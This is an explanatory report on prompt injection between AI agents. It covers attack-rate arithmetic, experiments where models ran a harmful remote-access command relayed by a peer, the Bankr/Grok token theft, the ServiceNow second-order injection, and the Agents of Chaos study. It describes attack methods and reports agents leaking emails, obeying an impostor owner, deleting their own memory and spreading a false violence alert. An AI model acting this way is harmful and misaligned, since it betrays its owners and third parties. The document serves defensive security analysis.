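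The order of models by resistance can reverse when the set of attacks changes. On the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most resistant of three related models, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna was the least resistant, at 43.9%. In OpenAI's tests, Luna was the most resistant and Sol the least, although the differences were small.

Some developers report tests with adaptive attackers. In one, the attacker had 200 attempts at each coding scenario, and attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of an Anthropic system card from June. These results are better evidence of resistance than similar scores on a fixed list of attacks, at least for coding and for attackers no stronger than the one in the test.

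### How small rates add up

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others, the probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.5's rate in the competition, this comes to about 63% for 200 attempts and 99.3% for 1,000.

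In practice, the chance that at least one attack succeeds often rises more slowly than it would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test with stronger attacks, in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

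One reason is that *p* differs between tasks. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on one task in twenty and never on the other nineteen. The average is again 0.5%, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts on a randomly chosen task has only about a 5% chance of success, because no number of attempts would work on most tasks.

The competition shows a similar pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success in every scenario and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in 13, or 35%. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

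Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees how the agent responded can improve the next attempt, so *p* rises. Once a text has worked, reusing it is far more likely to succeed than trying a new one. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, at least half worked again. If an attacker sent such a text to 1,000 people whose assistants used that model and had similar tasks and tools, it might work on about 500 of the assistants, compared with the 5 that the 0.5% average would suggest.

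### What falling rates are worth

By the same formula, an attacker needs about 140 independent attempts for an even chance of success if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working, and about 690 if the chance is 0.1%. Developers care about reducing a rate that is already small because every additional attempt takes effort and gives the defender another chance to notice. Google makes this argument for the defenses around its Gemini models, which it expects to push attackers toward methods that are easier to detect or need more resources. A large improvement can still leave a high risk. According to SecurityWeek, one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

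Developers can also combine defenses. Anthropic checks incoming text in some of its products for planted instructions, and in its coding agent it also checks the agent's actions, so an attack has to get past both. If the model obeyed 1% of planted texts and the check on actions missed 5% of the resulting tool calls, only 0.05% of attacks would succeed. This calculation again assumes that the two failures are independent, but an attacker may find a request that looks harmless enough to get past both the model and the check.

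Critics answer that an attacker needs only one success. Sending another email costs almost nothing, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents may process thousands of outside texts a day, so even a low success rate produces successful attacks. According to Schneier on Security, preventing the attack in general is impossible, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

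More realistic tests could settle some of this disagreement. Most published attack success rates come from tests of a model with some of its protections removed, whereas an attacker faces the finished product. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new three-week Gray Swan competition that pays for successful attacks on agents in the form that companies deploy.

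## Eighteen models asked by another agent to run a harmful command

In the attacks described so far, the agent that read an outsider's text also acted on it. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Calabria in Italy posted an experiment in which one agent read the text and asked another agent to carry out its instructions. In the latest version, all 18 models ran a harmful command for a peer agent at least once. The researchers concluded that models apply looser rules to other AI systems than to people. The 18-of-18 result is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the receiving agent's job was to do what its peer asked.

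### Three routes to the same command

The researchers gave each model a tool that could run commands on a computer. They then tried to make it install a program that would let an attacker control the machine remotely. They wrote the hostile text themselves and ran everything on isolated virtual machines. The setup they describe has no human approval step. The request reached the model in one of three ways:

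- **From a user.** The person typing to the agent made the request, which is a direct prompt injection.
- **From a document.** A user asked an innocent question, and the agent searched a collection of documents for the answer. One of the documents contained the request, hidden from human readers.
- **From a peer agent.** One agent answered the user's question and read the document, as before. It then passed the command to a second agent, which had the tool. The second agent never dealt with the user or saw the document.

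The team tried six versions of the hostile request by each route and counted a model as vulnerable if at least one worked. The last column of this table instead counts all 108 attempts by each route.

| Source of the request | Models that ran the command at least once | Attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
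| Peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

When the request came from a document or another agent, the user could still get a correct answer to the original question and see no sign of the attack.

The first version of the experiment covered 17 models and had much lower figures, at 41.2% for users, 52.9% for documents and 82.4% for peers. The wider range of requests in the later version probably explains most of the rise. A model counts as vulnerable after a single success, so each additional request gives it another chance to fail.

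The same rule makes the gap between 94.4% and 100% look more informative than it is. The gap comes from one model, Llama 4, which refused all six requests from a user but ran the command in four of six attempts for a peer. Counts of individual attempts are more informative. Claude 4 Opus ran the command in two of six attempts for a user and five of six for a peer, and Claude 4 Sonnet ran it in one of six for a user and four of six for a peer. But five of the other models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3, ran it slightly less often for a peer than for a user. Requests from a peer made the most difference for the models that refused users most often.

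### What the 100% means

The researchers interpret their results to mean that models trust other agents too much. They suggest that safety training mostly covers conversations between a person and an AI system, so models learn to be suspicious of requests from people but not from other agents. The results for Llama 4 and the two Claude models fit this explanation.

The other reading is that the system gave the receiving agent no way to identify who had asked. The agent had standing instructions that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. It had no user of its own, so the peer took the place a user normally has. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement, in which sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently.

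This second reading explains why the agent accepted the peer as a source of work, but it doesn't fully excuse the agent. A command that gives a stranger control of a computer is dangerous whoever sends it, and the agent could have refused it for that reason. But five models identified the command as malicious and still ran it for a user in at least one attempt. The researchers think models treat having a tool as permission to use it, which would make the sender less important however the command arrives.

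The wording changed along with the sender. When the command came from the user or a document, the surrounding text pressed the model to run it. In the example the researchers published, the peer forwarded only the command. A pushy message can make a model more cautious, so the receiving agent may have obeyed because the peer's message looked less suspicious, regardless of how much it trusted its peer.

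A smaller test with three models reversed the order of the results. The researchers replaced the general tool with one meant only for checking network connections. Agents still ran the harmful command when it came from a user or a document, but none ran it for a peer, because they took only the network address from the peer's message. When the researchers gave the agents a tool with more powerful options, all three models ran the command for a peer again. The risk from a peer therefore depends heavily on what the receiving agent's tools can do.

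Which reading is right matters in practice because deployed Bankr and ServiceNow agents have acted on another agent's message, and Microsoft has studied how messages spread through a network of more than 100 agents. If models trust machines too much, developers could try to train them to be less trusting, but training alone cannot supply information if that is what the receiver lacks.

### A comparison that would separate the readings

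A better experiment would give the receiving agent the same words each time and change only the label on the sender. The label could name a person the agent works for, another agent with the same owner, an unknown person or a stranger's agent. Both the unknown person and the stranger's agent are necessary because, if the test compared only the agent's owner with a stranger's agent, any difference could come from the sender's authority or from its being a machine.

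If models trust machines too readily, the receiver should obey the stranger's agent more often than the unknown person, whereas if it only lacks information, it should treat the two alike. Another version of the test could show the receiver a reliable record of who first made the request. If missing information is the only problem, the receiver should then refuse commands that started with an outsider and still carry out those that started with its owner. The test would also need harmless commands, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would appear perfectly safe.

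Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar comparison with answers instead of commands. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed each model seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. They measured conformity, the share of trials in which the model gave up its own judgment and adopted the wrong answer. Conformity was 17.4% when the participants were labeled as AI assistants, 11.8% when they were labeled as humans and 13.3% when they had no label. The difference between the human and unlabeled results could be due to chance.

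These models followed AI peers somewhat more than people, but the reason may have little to do with the peers being machines. Soffer and colleagues also told models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and that other participants were blue or green, without giving the colors any meaning. Conformity was 16.4% with a blue majority and 4.2% with a green one, a larger gap than the one between AI and human participants. Models may simply side with whoever shares their label, in which case an outsider's agent could gain influence by claiming to belong to the same group.

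Asking the models to reason before answering halved their conformity to unlabeled participants, to 6.7%, and their extra conformity to their own group was no longer statistically significant on average. Adding a participant who gave the correct answer was less useful. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from the other group, conformity rose from 16.7% without the dissenter to 21.4%. A system that relies on one agent to correct the others could therefore fail if the others see it as an outsider.

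Whether the sender is a person or a machine may also matter less when the sender wants something done. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grouped requests by the sender they named and found that agents acted on them at similar rates regardless of sender, including 40.3% for a family or household member. This fits the idea that agents often pay little attention to who is asking, which would lead them to obey another agent even without any special trust in machines.

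### When designers set the level of trust

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied disclosure between agents that were both trying to be helpful, with no text planted by an outsider. One agent, the keeper, held sensitive information, and another, the seeker, needed some of it for a task. For example, a project manager's agent asks what a team costs so it can plan next quarter's budget. The keeper can give the total payroll, say $50,000 a month, without revealing anyone's name or salary.

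The researchers set the keeper's trust in the seeker, written τ, to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They expected the keeper to give only the total at 0.1, to also give average salaries for each job level at 0.5, and to give individual names and salaries at 0.9. They ran 1,488 exchanges in 19 situations, set in a company, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony. The keepers and seekers ran on DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and Llama-3-8B models and had no access to tools or the internet.

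Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of exchanges in which the keeper disclosed more than the task required. If *G* is the set of exchanges in one situation at one level of trust, *O* is what the keeper disclosed in an exchange and *A* is the minimum necessary information, then

over-exposure rate = (number of exchanges in *G* where *O* contains something outside *A*) / (number of exchanges in *G*).

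Higher trust made the agents more likely both to complete their tasks and to disclose too much. In one of the deep-sea exchanges, the seeker tried to get an access code to repair part of a submarine. The keeper protected the code at low trust but often shared some or all of it at high trust. The direction of the effect was the same across models and the software frameworks that connected the agents, but its size varied.

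This "trust-vulnerability paradox" is less surprising given how Xu and colleagues defined trust. Raising τ loosens the rules on when the keeper should refuse or verify a request and makes its answers more detailed, so the keeper naturally discloses more. The experiment measures how much more an agent discloses when it is configured to be trusting. It does not measure how much a model trusts other agents without being told to, and it has no human seeker for comparison.

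The rate is also a deliberately high estimate. In the strict version of the measure, *A* is empty, so any sensitive information counts as over-exposure, even an access code that the seeker needed for a repair. The results are more useful for comparing levels of trust than for predicting how often a company's agents would leak its secrets.

### What models report about their trust

In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues compared models' reported trust in another agent with their behavior. The study, published in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. In each test, both agents ran on the same model.

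The researchers tried to build trust in several ways. In some conversations, one agent made three rounds of small talk with the other. In others, the researchers supplied a friendly exchange they had written in advance, or a system prompt that described a long collaboration. They then measured trust in three ways:

- The agent answered 18 questions from a psychological questionnaire for people in close relationships, such as whether it had found the other agent thoroughly dependable.
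- The agent played an investment game. It could hand over money that would multiply in the other agent's hands, but the other agent did not have to return any of it.
- The other agent argued against one of the agent's answers, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its mind.

GPT-4o reported much more trust in its partner after the small talk, while DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers barely changed. Every way of building trust made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. But the correlation between reported trust and the behavioral measures ranged from small to strongly negative, so a model that reported more trust could be less willing to act on it.

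Buyl and colleagues suspect that the models' answers to the questionnaire reflected politeness and a habit of agreeing. The persuasion results matter more for security because they suggest that an outsider's agent could gain influence through a short friendly conversation before asking for anything. However, the experiment only measured changes in opinion. It did not test whether a friendly peer could get an agent to run a command, or compare a friendly agent with an equally friendly person.

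### Tests on 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Calabria experiment or Buyl and colleagues' trust-building study on 2026 models. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) restates the trust-vulnerability paradox and uses it to argue that an agent's permissions should depend on how far others can trust it. Other researchers have tested newer models on related questions.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put coding agents in teams with a peer that admitted to cheating on a broken test. Of the 420 agents, 332 read the peer's message, but agents in only 9 of the 140 teams posted anything. Two Claude Opus agents replied by urging the peer to tell its user. Another agent justified its workaround to its own user by saying it was consistent with what other agents, including the peer, had reported doing. One such case doesn't show that the peer caused the cheating.

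*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on current products. The researchers tested Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, on 180 questions about invented facts. The answers were in a store of files, and the researchers had added forged records supporting a wrong answer. The forgeries had two visible flaws. They were older than the records they supposedly corrected, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

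When Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself in Claude Code, it accepted the wrong answer once in 180 questions. When it had to send Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, to read the same files, it accepted the wrong answer 75 times. In Codex, which was tested with a different forgery, GPT-5.6 Sol was never misled when it read the files itself, but was misled 44 times when the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra read them. With a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator, there were no errors in Claude Code and one in Codex, so receiving information from another agent was not enough to cause the failure. The weaker reader missed or left out signs of forgery that the stronger model would have noticed.

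The orchestrator, Opus, also contributed to the failure. Haiku's report mentioned the missing reference line in 96 of the 180 cases, and Opus still accepted the wrong answer in 21 of those 96. When the report didn't mention the missing line, Opus accepted the wrong answer in 54 of 84 cases. Wang and Mannby did not control what Haiku reported, so other differences between the reports may explain part of this gap.

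The researchers also varied how the same false report reached an agent. Agents adopted its claim 85% of the time when it arrived as a sub-agent's result and 46% of the time when it arrived as a message from a peer. An agent may give more weight to information it asked for than to a claim another agent volunteers. The instruction hierarchy doesn't prevent this because it ranks instructions, not facts.

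Explicit instructions to automated readers failed wherever Wang and Mannby planted them, but the forged records worked without giving any instructions. The failures are encouraging, but they do not overturn the Calabria result, because no agent in Wang and Mannby's experiment asked another to run a harmful command.

Wang and Mannby suspect that delegating leaves the orchestrator with no occasion to check the files itself. Opus made an average of 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby have not tested whether forcing the orchestrator to check one original record would prevent the errors. The attack did not work in a code repository, where a single search was enough to verify a claim.

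## Bankr and ServiceNow agents that acted on another agent's message

On May 4, 2026, a trading agent named Bankrbot moved three billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet tied to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Bankrbot was acting on a post that an outsider had led Grok to write. Six months earlier, the security company AppOmni had shown that text in a support ticket could lead one ServiceNow agent to enlist a second agent with more powerful tools. In both products, as in the Calabria experiment, the second agent was supposed to carry out the requests it received.

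### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences. A user tags Bankrbot in a public post with a request, such as sending tokens to a friend, and Bankrbot makes the transaction. The first time an X account interacts with the service, Bankr creates a wallet for it. Bankr said in a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet".

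Grok got its wallet in March 2025, when an X user asked it to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr's system created the token. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, writes that the user gave the order to create it, while Coinlive reports that Bankrbot mistook Grok's suggestion for an order. Bankr's system treated Grok as the token's creator, which fits Coinlive's version. Grok's wallet received a share of the fees from every trade.

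Later that day, another user got Grok to hand over about 4 ether of these fees. Bankr announced that Bankrbot would stop responding to Grok. Its pseudonymous founder, 0xDeployer, said Grok "was not designed to responsibly manage its own wallet". The fees kept coming in, and a week later Peaster put them at more than $600,000. Bankr therefore knew 14 months before the larger theft that strangers could spend Grok's money by talking to Grok, and that the wallet was worth attacking.

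### The transfer on May 4

According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* and press reports, the theft went as follows:

1. An outsider sent Grok's wallet a membership token for Bankr Club, a program for frequent users.
2. The outsider posted an encoded message on X and asked Grok to translate it and pass it on to Bankrbot.
3. Grok published a reply that tagged Bankrbot and contained a plain instruction to send the tokens to a particular wallet.
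4. Bankrbot made the transfer.
5. The recipient moved the tokens to another wallet and sold them, and the outsider's X account disappeared within minutes.

Some of these steps rest on much better evidence than others:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Three billion DRB left Grok's wallet | Bankrbot's own report and the public transaction record | Confirmed |
| Bankrbot acted on an instruction from Grok | Bankr's statement | Confirmed by Bankr |
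| The outsider asked Grok to translate an encoded message | Other people's posts about a message that no longer exists | Unconfirmed |
| The membership token widened the wallet's powers | An X user's account and a security firm's analysis | Reported, but its importance is unclear |
| Bankr had lost its rule against acting on Grok's replies | 0xDeployer's statement | Admitted by Bankr, disputed by a security vendor |
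| The outsider returned about 80% of the value | Bankr's statement | Details unverified |

The outsider's message had been deleted, so CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructed the attack route from posts around the incident. According to John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, nobody has recovered the message's exact text. Grok later posted that a prompt injection had hit its wallet, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot may just repeat what other people have written about an event.

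The number of tokens is certain, but their value depends on the price used. BeInCrypto values them at roughly $150,000 and the AI Incident Database at about $200,000, while OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range between the two. The security firm SlowMist calculated $174,570, or about $0.00006 per token.

### The membership token

John, relying on an X user's account, reports that the membership token let Grok's wallet make transfers without manual approval. SlowMist similarly found that activating a membership was enough to obtain high-risk permissions, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*.

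It is hard to tell how much the token contributed. Grok's wallet had already sent ether to a stranger in March 2025, before Bankr launched the Club, so at that time a wallet could make transfers without a membership. Bankr later rewrote its agent and may have changed the rules.

If the reports are right, Bankr set a wallet's powers according to what it held, so an outsider could change those powers by sending it a gift. The same thing had happened in 2025. Coinlive reports that creating a token then required holding 5 million of Bankr's own tokens, worth about $1,000. Grok's wallet had too few to create DRB, so a member of the public sent the rest. Such a requirement can discourage people from misusing their own accounts, because they have to pay to meet it, but it doesn't protect an account's money from an outsider who is willing to pay.

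### The rule that Bankr lost

0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankrbot had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies. The rule was meant to stop one language model from passing a prompt injection to another, but Bankr left it out when rewriting the agent.

Mehta (2026), the technology chief of the security company Cequence, instead writes in *Encoded Prompt Injection* that the rule still existed but the membership token provided another way around it. 0xDeployer's version is more credible because Bankr's developers know their own code and admitting that they dropped a safeguard is embarrassing. Mehta's version also supports the case for Cequence's product, which checks agents' actions.

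The rule had named only Grok as an untrustworthy sender. It did not address the underlying problem, which was that strangers could decide what Grok posted. Any other chatbot with an X account and a Bankr wallet could have had the same weakness, and the rule would not have covered it.

### What Bankrbot could and could not establish

Before sending the tokens, Bankrbot needed the answers to four questions:

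1. Did the message come from Grok's account? It did. The outsider did not forge the post or steal a password.
2. Did that account control the wallet? Under Bankr's rule, it did.
3. Was the wallet allowed to make the transfer? It was, perhaps because of the membership token.
4. Did anyone entitled to the funds want the transfer? Bankrbot had no way to find out.

For an ordinary account, the answer to the first question usually answers the last one too. If only Maria can post from her account, a request posted from it to send her tokens is good evidence that she wants to send them. The inference can fail if someone steals her password, but that takes some effort.

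Grok's account is different because it exists to write replies for strangers. A person who asks Grok to translate a sentence in effect chooses the words of a post on its account. The public could therefore control what the account posted without having any right to the wallet, but Bankr's rule treated control of the posts as a right to the wallet. Better proof of the sender's identity, such as a digital signature on every post, would only have confirmed that the post came from Grok.

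The instruction hierarchy would not have prevented the transfer either. Bankr let each account control its own wallet as a user, so Bankrbot treated Grok's post as a user's instruction, and the transfer broke no higher-ranking rule.

Even if the transfer had required human approval, it was unclear who should have given it. The wallet had accumulated hundreds of thousands of dollars, but no person was clearly responsible for deciding how to use them. 0xDeployer said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Bankr said that it did not hold the money or the keys. SlowMist disagreed, saying that Bankr had created the wallet and held it in custody. Whatever the formal arrangement, Bankr's system could spend the tokens, since it signed the transfer.

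Mehta argues that Grok did its job correctly by decoding the text it received and replying, and that the fault was entirely Bankrbot's. This is mostly fair, because Grok held no keys and a chatbot that refused to repeat any sentence resembling an order would be a poor translator. But Grok's reply also tagged an agent that could act on it. CryptoSlate suggests checking a chatbot's replies for text that looks like a command to another tool before publishing them. This could have stopped the reply, but xAI would have needed to know which other companies' agents were reading Grok's posts and what they would treat as a command.

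### What was returned and what Bankr changed

Bankr said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that it would discuss the rest with the DRB community. SlowMist put the share at 80% to 88%, paid in ether and USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. SlowMist also said the parties treated the remainder as an unofficial "bug bounty", a reward companies pay researchers for reporting flaws. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected that description and called the episode theft. It said the outsider offered to return the 80% only after members had identified him. AMBCrypto noted that official statements had not fully verified the details of the recovery.

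If the Task Force is right, the money came back because the outsider failed to stay anonymous. Bankr could not reverse the payment, as a bank sometimes can, because a completed blockchain transfer is final. A limit on transfer size or a list of approved recipients would have applied before the money left. CryptoSlate points out that Bankr's documentation already described lists of approved recipients and a read-only mode.

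Bankr has since put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed users to optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on an account's replies on X. These protect people who manage their own wallets and know about the risk, but they would do little for a wallet like Grok's, which nobody was managing.

Two weeks after the theft, Bankr suspended transactions because an attacker had got into 14 users' wallets and taken about $150,000. *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026) reports that SlowMist's founder, Yu Xian, again blamed the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. But Bankr warned the victims that the attacker might have their seed phrases, the secret words that give full control of a wallet, and told them to scan their devices for malware. Someone with a seed phrase can take the money without involving any agent, so the second incident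 is not good evidence of another attack through Grok.

### How one ServiceNow agent finds another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal records. Its Now Assist product adds AI agents that read and change those records. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found that an employee with few permissions could use these agents to read a ticket that the employee could not open directly.

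The attack relied on agent discovery, a feature that lets an agent find help with a task it cannot finish alone. Nobody has to connect the two agents in advance. One component of Now Assist manages the task, and when it needs another agent, a second component searches for the most suitable one. Three conditions have to hold, and all of them did by default:

- The language model behind the agents supports discovery. Both of the models that customers could choose as the default did.
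- The agents belong to the same team. Now Assist automatically put agents in one team when a company made them available through the same chat channel.
- The agents are marked as discoverable. Now Assist did this when a company published them.

Costello notes that administrators often did not realize their agents were in a team. A company might give one agent the job of sorting tickets and another the power to edit records, and assume the first could only sort tickets.

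### The test with two tickets

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and categorized support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello also created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's.

Acting as the ordinary user, Costello submitted a ticket whose description contained a request for the contents of a restricted ticket. When the administrator later asked the first agent to work on the new ticket, the agent read the description and enlisted the record-management agent, which read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could see them.

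AppOmni calls this a "second-order" prompt injection, because the hostile text is stored in a record that someone else's agent later reads. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

### Whose permissions applied

By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, which in Costello's test was the administrator. The software applied permissions correctly when it blocked the ordinary user from seeing the restricted ticket and let the administrator's agent open it, but it didn't check who had written the request. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the administrator's access in place of the compiler's.

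TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the weakness as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. This is slightly misleading for the test with two tickets. The second agent had better tools, but both agents were available only to the administrator and, by default, would have had the administrator's permissions. Giving the first agent few tools was supposed to limit the damage it could do, and discovery removed that limit by letting it use another agent's tools.

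ServiceNow could in principle limit an agent that has read a ticket to whatever the ticket's author is allowed to do. The agent then could not have copied the restricted ticket, because the ordinary user could not open it. But the limit would also hinder routine work, since an administrator who asks an agent to resolve an employee's problem often needs it to use records that the employee cannot see.

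### Settings that would have stopped the attack

Costello writes that these attacks succeed only when agents' tools run autonomously. In supervised mode, a person reviews each action before the agent takes it. An administrator who had asked for a ticket to be categorized would have seen a request to copy another ticket's contents into a record, and could have refused it. Costello recommends supervision for any tool that can change records or send email.

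Another setting, off by default, could undo this protection. If a company switched it on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool would run all its tools autonomously, including those a person was supposed to supervise.

Costello also advises companies to divide their agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task. The ticket-sorting agent could not have enlisted the record-management agent if the two had been in separate teams. An outsider's text could still mislead the ticket-sorting agent, but the damage would be limited to what the agents in its team could do.

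### ServiceNow's reply

Costello reported the findings to ServiceNow, which confirmed that the behavior was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI".

The reply is accurate about each part of the system. ServiceNow intended agents to find each other and to use the permissions of the person they were helping. It presumably did not intend to let ordinary users read restricted tickets, but the intended parts together produced that result, so a company looking for a broken component would not have found one.

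By calling the behavior intended, ServiceNow also left its customers responsible for preventing the attack. Unlike Microsoft's customers after EchoLeak, they had to learn about the risk, find the relevant settings and decide which conveniences to give up. An administrator who doesn't know that the agents are in a team has no reason to look for those settings. This is an argument for safer defaults, even though customers know best which of their agents need to work together.

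AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding. On November 19, 2025, AppOmni (2025) announced a product to protect ServiceNow's agents from prompt injection, and Costello's account recommends it. But ServiceNow confirmed how the features worked, so readers don't have to trust AppOmni for the central facts. Costello doesn't give the number of attempts, so it is less certain how often the attack would succeed.

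### A theft between companies and a weakness inside one

The Bankr case is stronger evidence that people will attack agents this way, because someone did and took money. The ServiceNow case is better evidence of how such an attack works, because Costello controlled both tickets and both agents and could follow the request from one to the other, whereas the outsider's message to Grok is gone. But Costello's test involved no real victim, and AppOmni reported no attack on a ServiceNow customer.

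Anyone with an X account could write to Grok, while Costello's attacker needed an account on the company's ServiceNow system with permission to create tickets. The danger in the ServiceNow case therefore comes mainly from employees or from someone who has taken over an employee's account. The potential harm is still large, because an attacker who became an administrator could then act without the agents.

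ServiceNow could trace a request to its author much more easily than Bankr could. It ran both agents, knew which user had started the conversation and recorded who had created the ticket. It had the information it needed but did not use it to decide what the agents could do. Bankr did not run Grok and could not see why Grok had written a particular post. It could perhaps have looked up the message Grok was answering, but this would not have shown who was entitled to spend the money.

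Bankr had the simpler remedy of ignoring Grok. Its customers could trade without a chatbot's help, so they lost very little when Bankr blocked it. ServiceNow's customers would lose more by switching off discovery, because they use it for work that one agent cannot finish alone. They have to decide which agents may enlist which others, and which of the resulting actions a person should approve.

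## The Agents of Chaos study of assistants with email and memory

Bankr checked which account a request came from, and ServiceNow checked who had started the conversation. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants whose language model largely had to determine who was entitled to give it orders. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers wrote to six of these assistants, and many of them tried to make the assistants act against their owners' interests. One outsider took over an assistant by using its owner's name. Other attacks failed, and in one case an assistant warned another about a researcher's requests.

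### Six assistants and their owners

The assistants ran on OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorized Cline release installed on users' computers. OpenClaw connects a language model to messaging services, files and other tools. Four of the assistants, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6.

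Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account. It also had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Owners, other researchers and agents talked on Discord, a group-chat service. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own files, including their operating instructions. Nobody had to approve individual actions.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory in text files, and anything the agent does not write down is lost when a session ends. At every step, OpenClaw adds several of these files to the prompt, including the agent's instructions and a description of its owner. In private conversations, it also adds a file of long-term notes. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but in this study people started most of the agents' actions.

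### Requests from people other than the owner

In the simplest attack, Natalie Shapira just asked Doug and Mira, without involving their owner, to list, create and transfer files and to show what the files contained. The agents carried out most of these requests and refused only those that looked openly suspicious, such as one for their configuration files. Doug also refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed the owner's private email address during the exchange.

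Another researcher, Aditya Ratan Jannali, got Ash to disclose emails that had nothing to do with Jannali. Jannali first complained that Ash had lost some emails. There had been a real fault, and Ash apologized. Eight hours later, in a private channel, Jannali said that time was short and asked for a list of the emails they had sent. Jannali then mentioned related emails from colleagues and asked for a table of everything received since the day before. Ash supplied the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to Jannali. When Jannali asked for the text as well, Ash sent the contents of nine unrelated emails.

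Each of Jannali's requests went only a little further than the one before, and the whole exchange looked like an effort to fix a fault that Ash had admitted. Jannali did not pretend to be the owner or plant instructions in a document.

The emails were in Ash's own mailbox, not its owner's, and some contained only a number puzzle. A similar attack on Jarvis exposed more sensitive material, which the researchers had invented and placed in its mailbox. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, number included. It apparently treated only a direct request for the number as dangerous.

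How far these agents exceeded their authority is debatable. On the study's home page, Shapira (2026) writes that the agents had a mandate to help any researcher who asked. This could cover moving a file for a colleague, but it is hard to argue that it covers reading out other people's mail. According to the full report, some of the people the agents served had no connection with the laboratory, and no owner had introduced them.

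### A false owner

Discord lets people change their display names, but each account keeps the same ID number. One researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people, and Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account's ID had not changed and refused.

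The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, including its own suspicions. It accepted the researcher as its owner based on the name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, changed its name and gave the researcher administrative access.

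In the first channel, Ash could compare the ID with the one on the researcher's earlier messages. In the new channel it had nothing to compare the ID with, apparently because its instructions contained the owner's display name but not the owner's ID. The instruction hierarchy would not have helped, because it does not establish which person is the user.

The method still worked nine days later. Posing as Chris, Natalie Shapira falsely told Ash that a certain person was planning violence and asked it to spread the news. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list, and several participants in the study soon asked what had happened.

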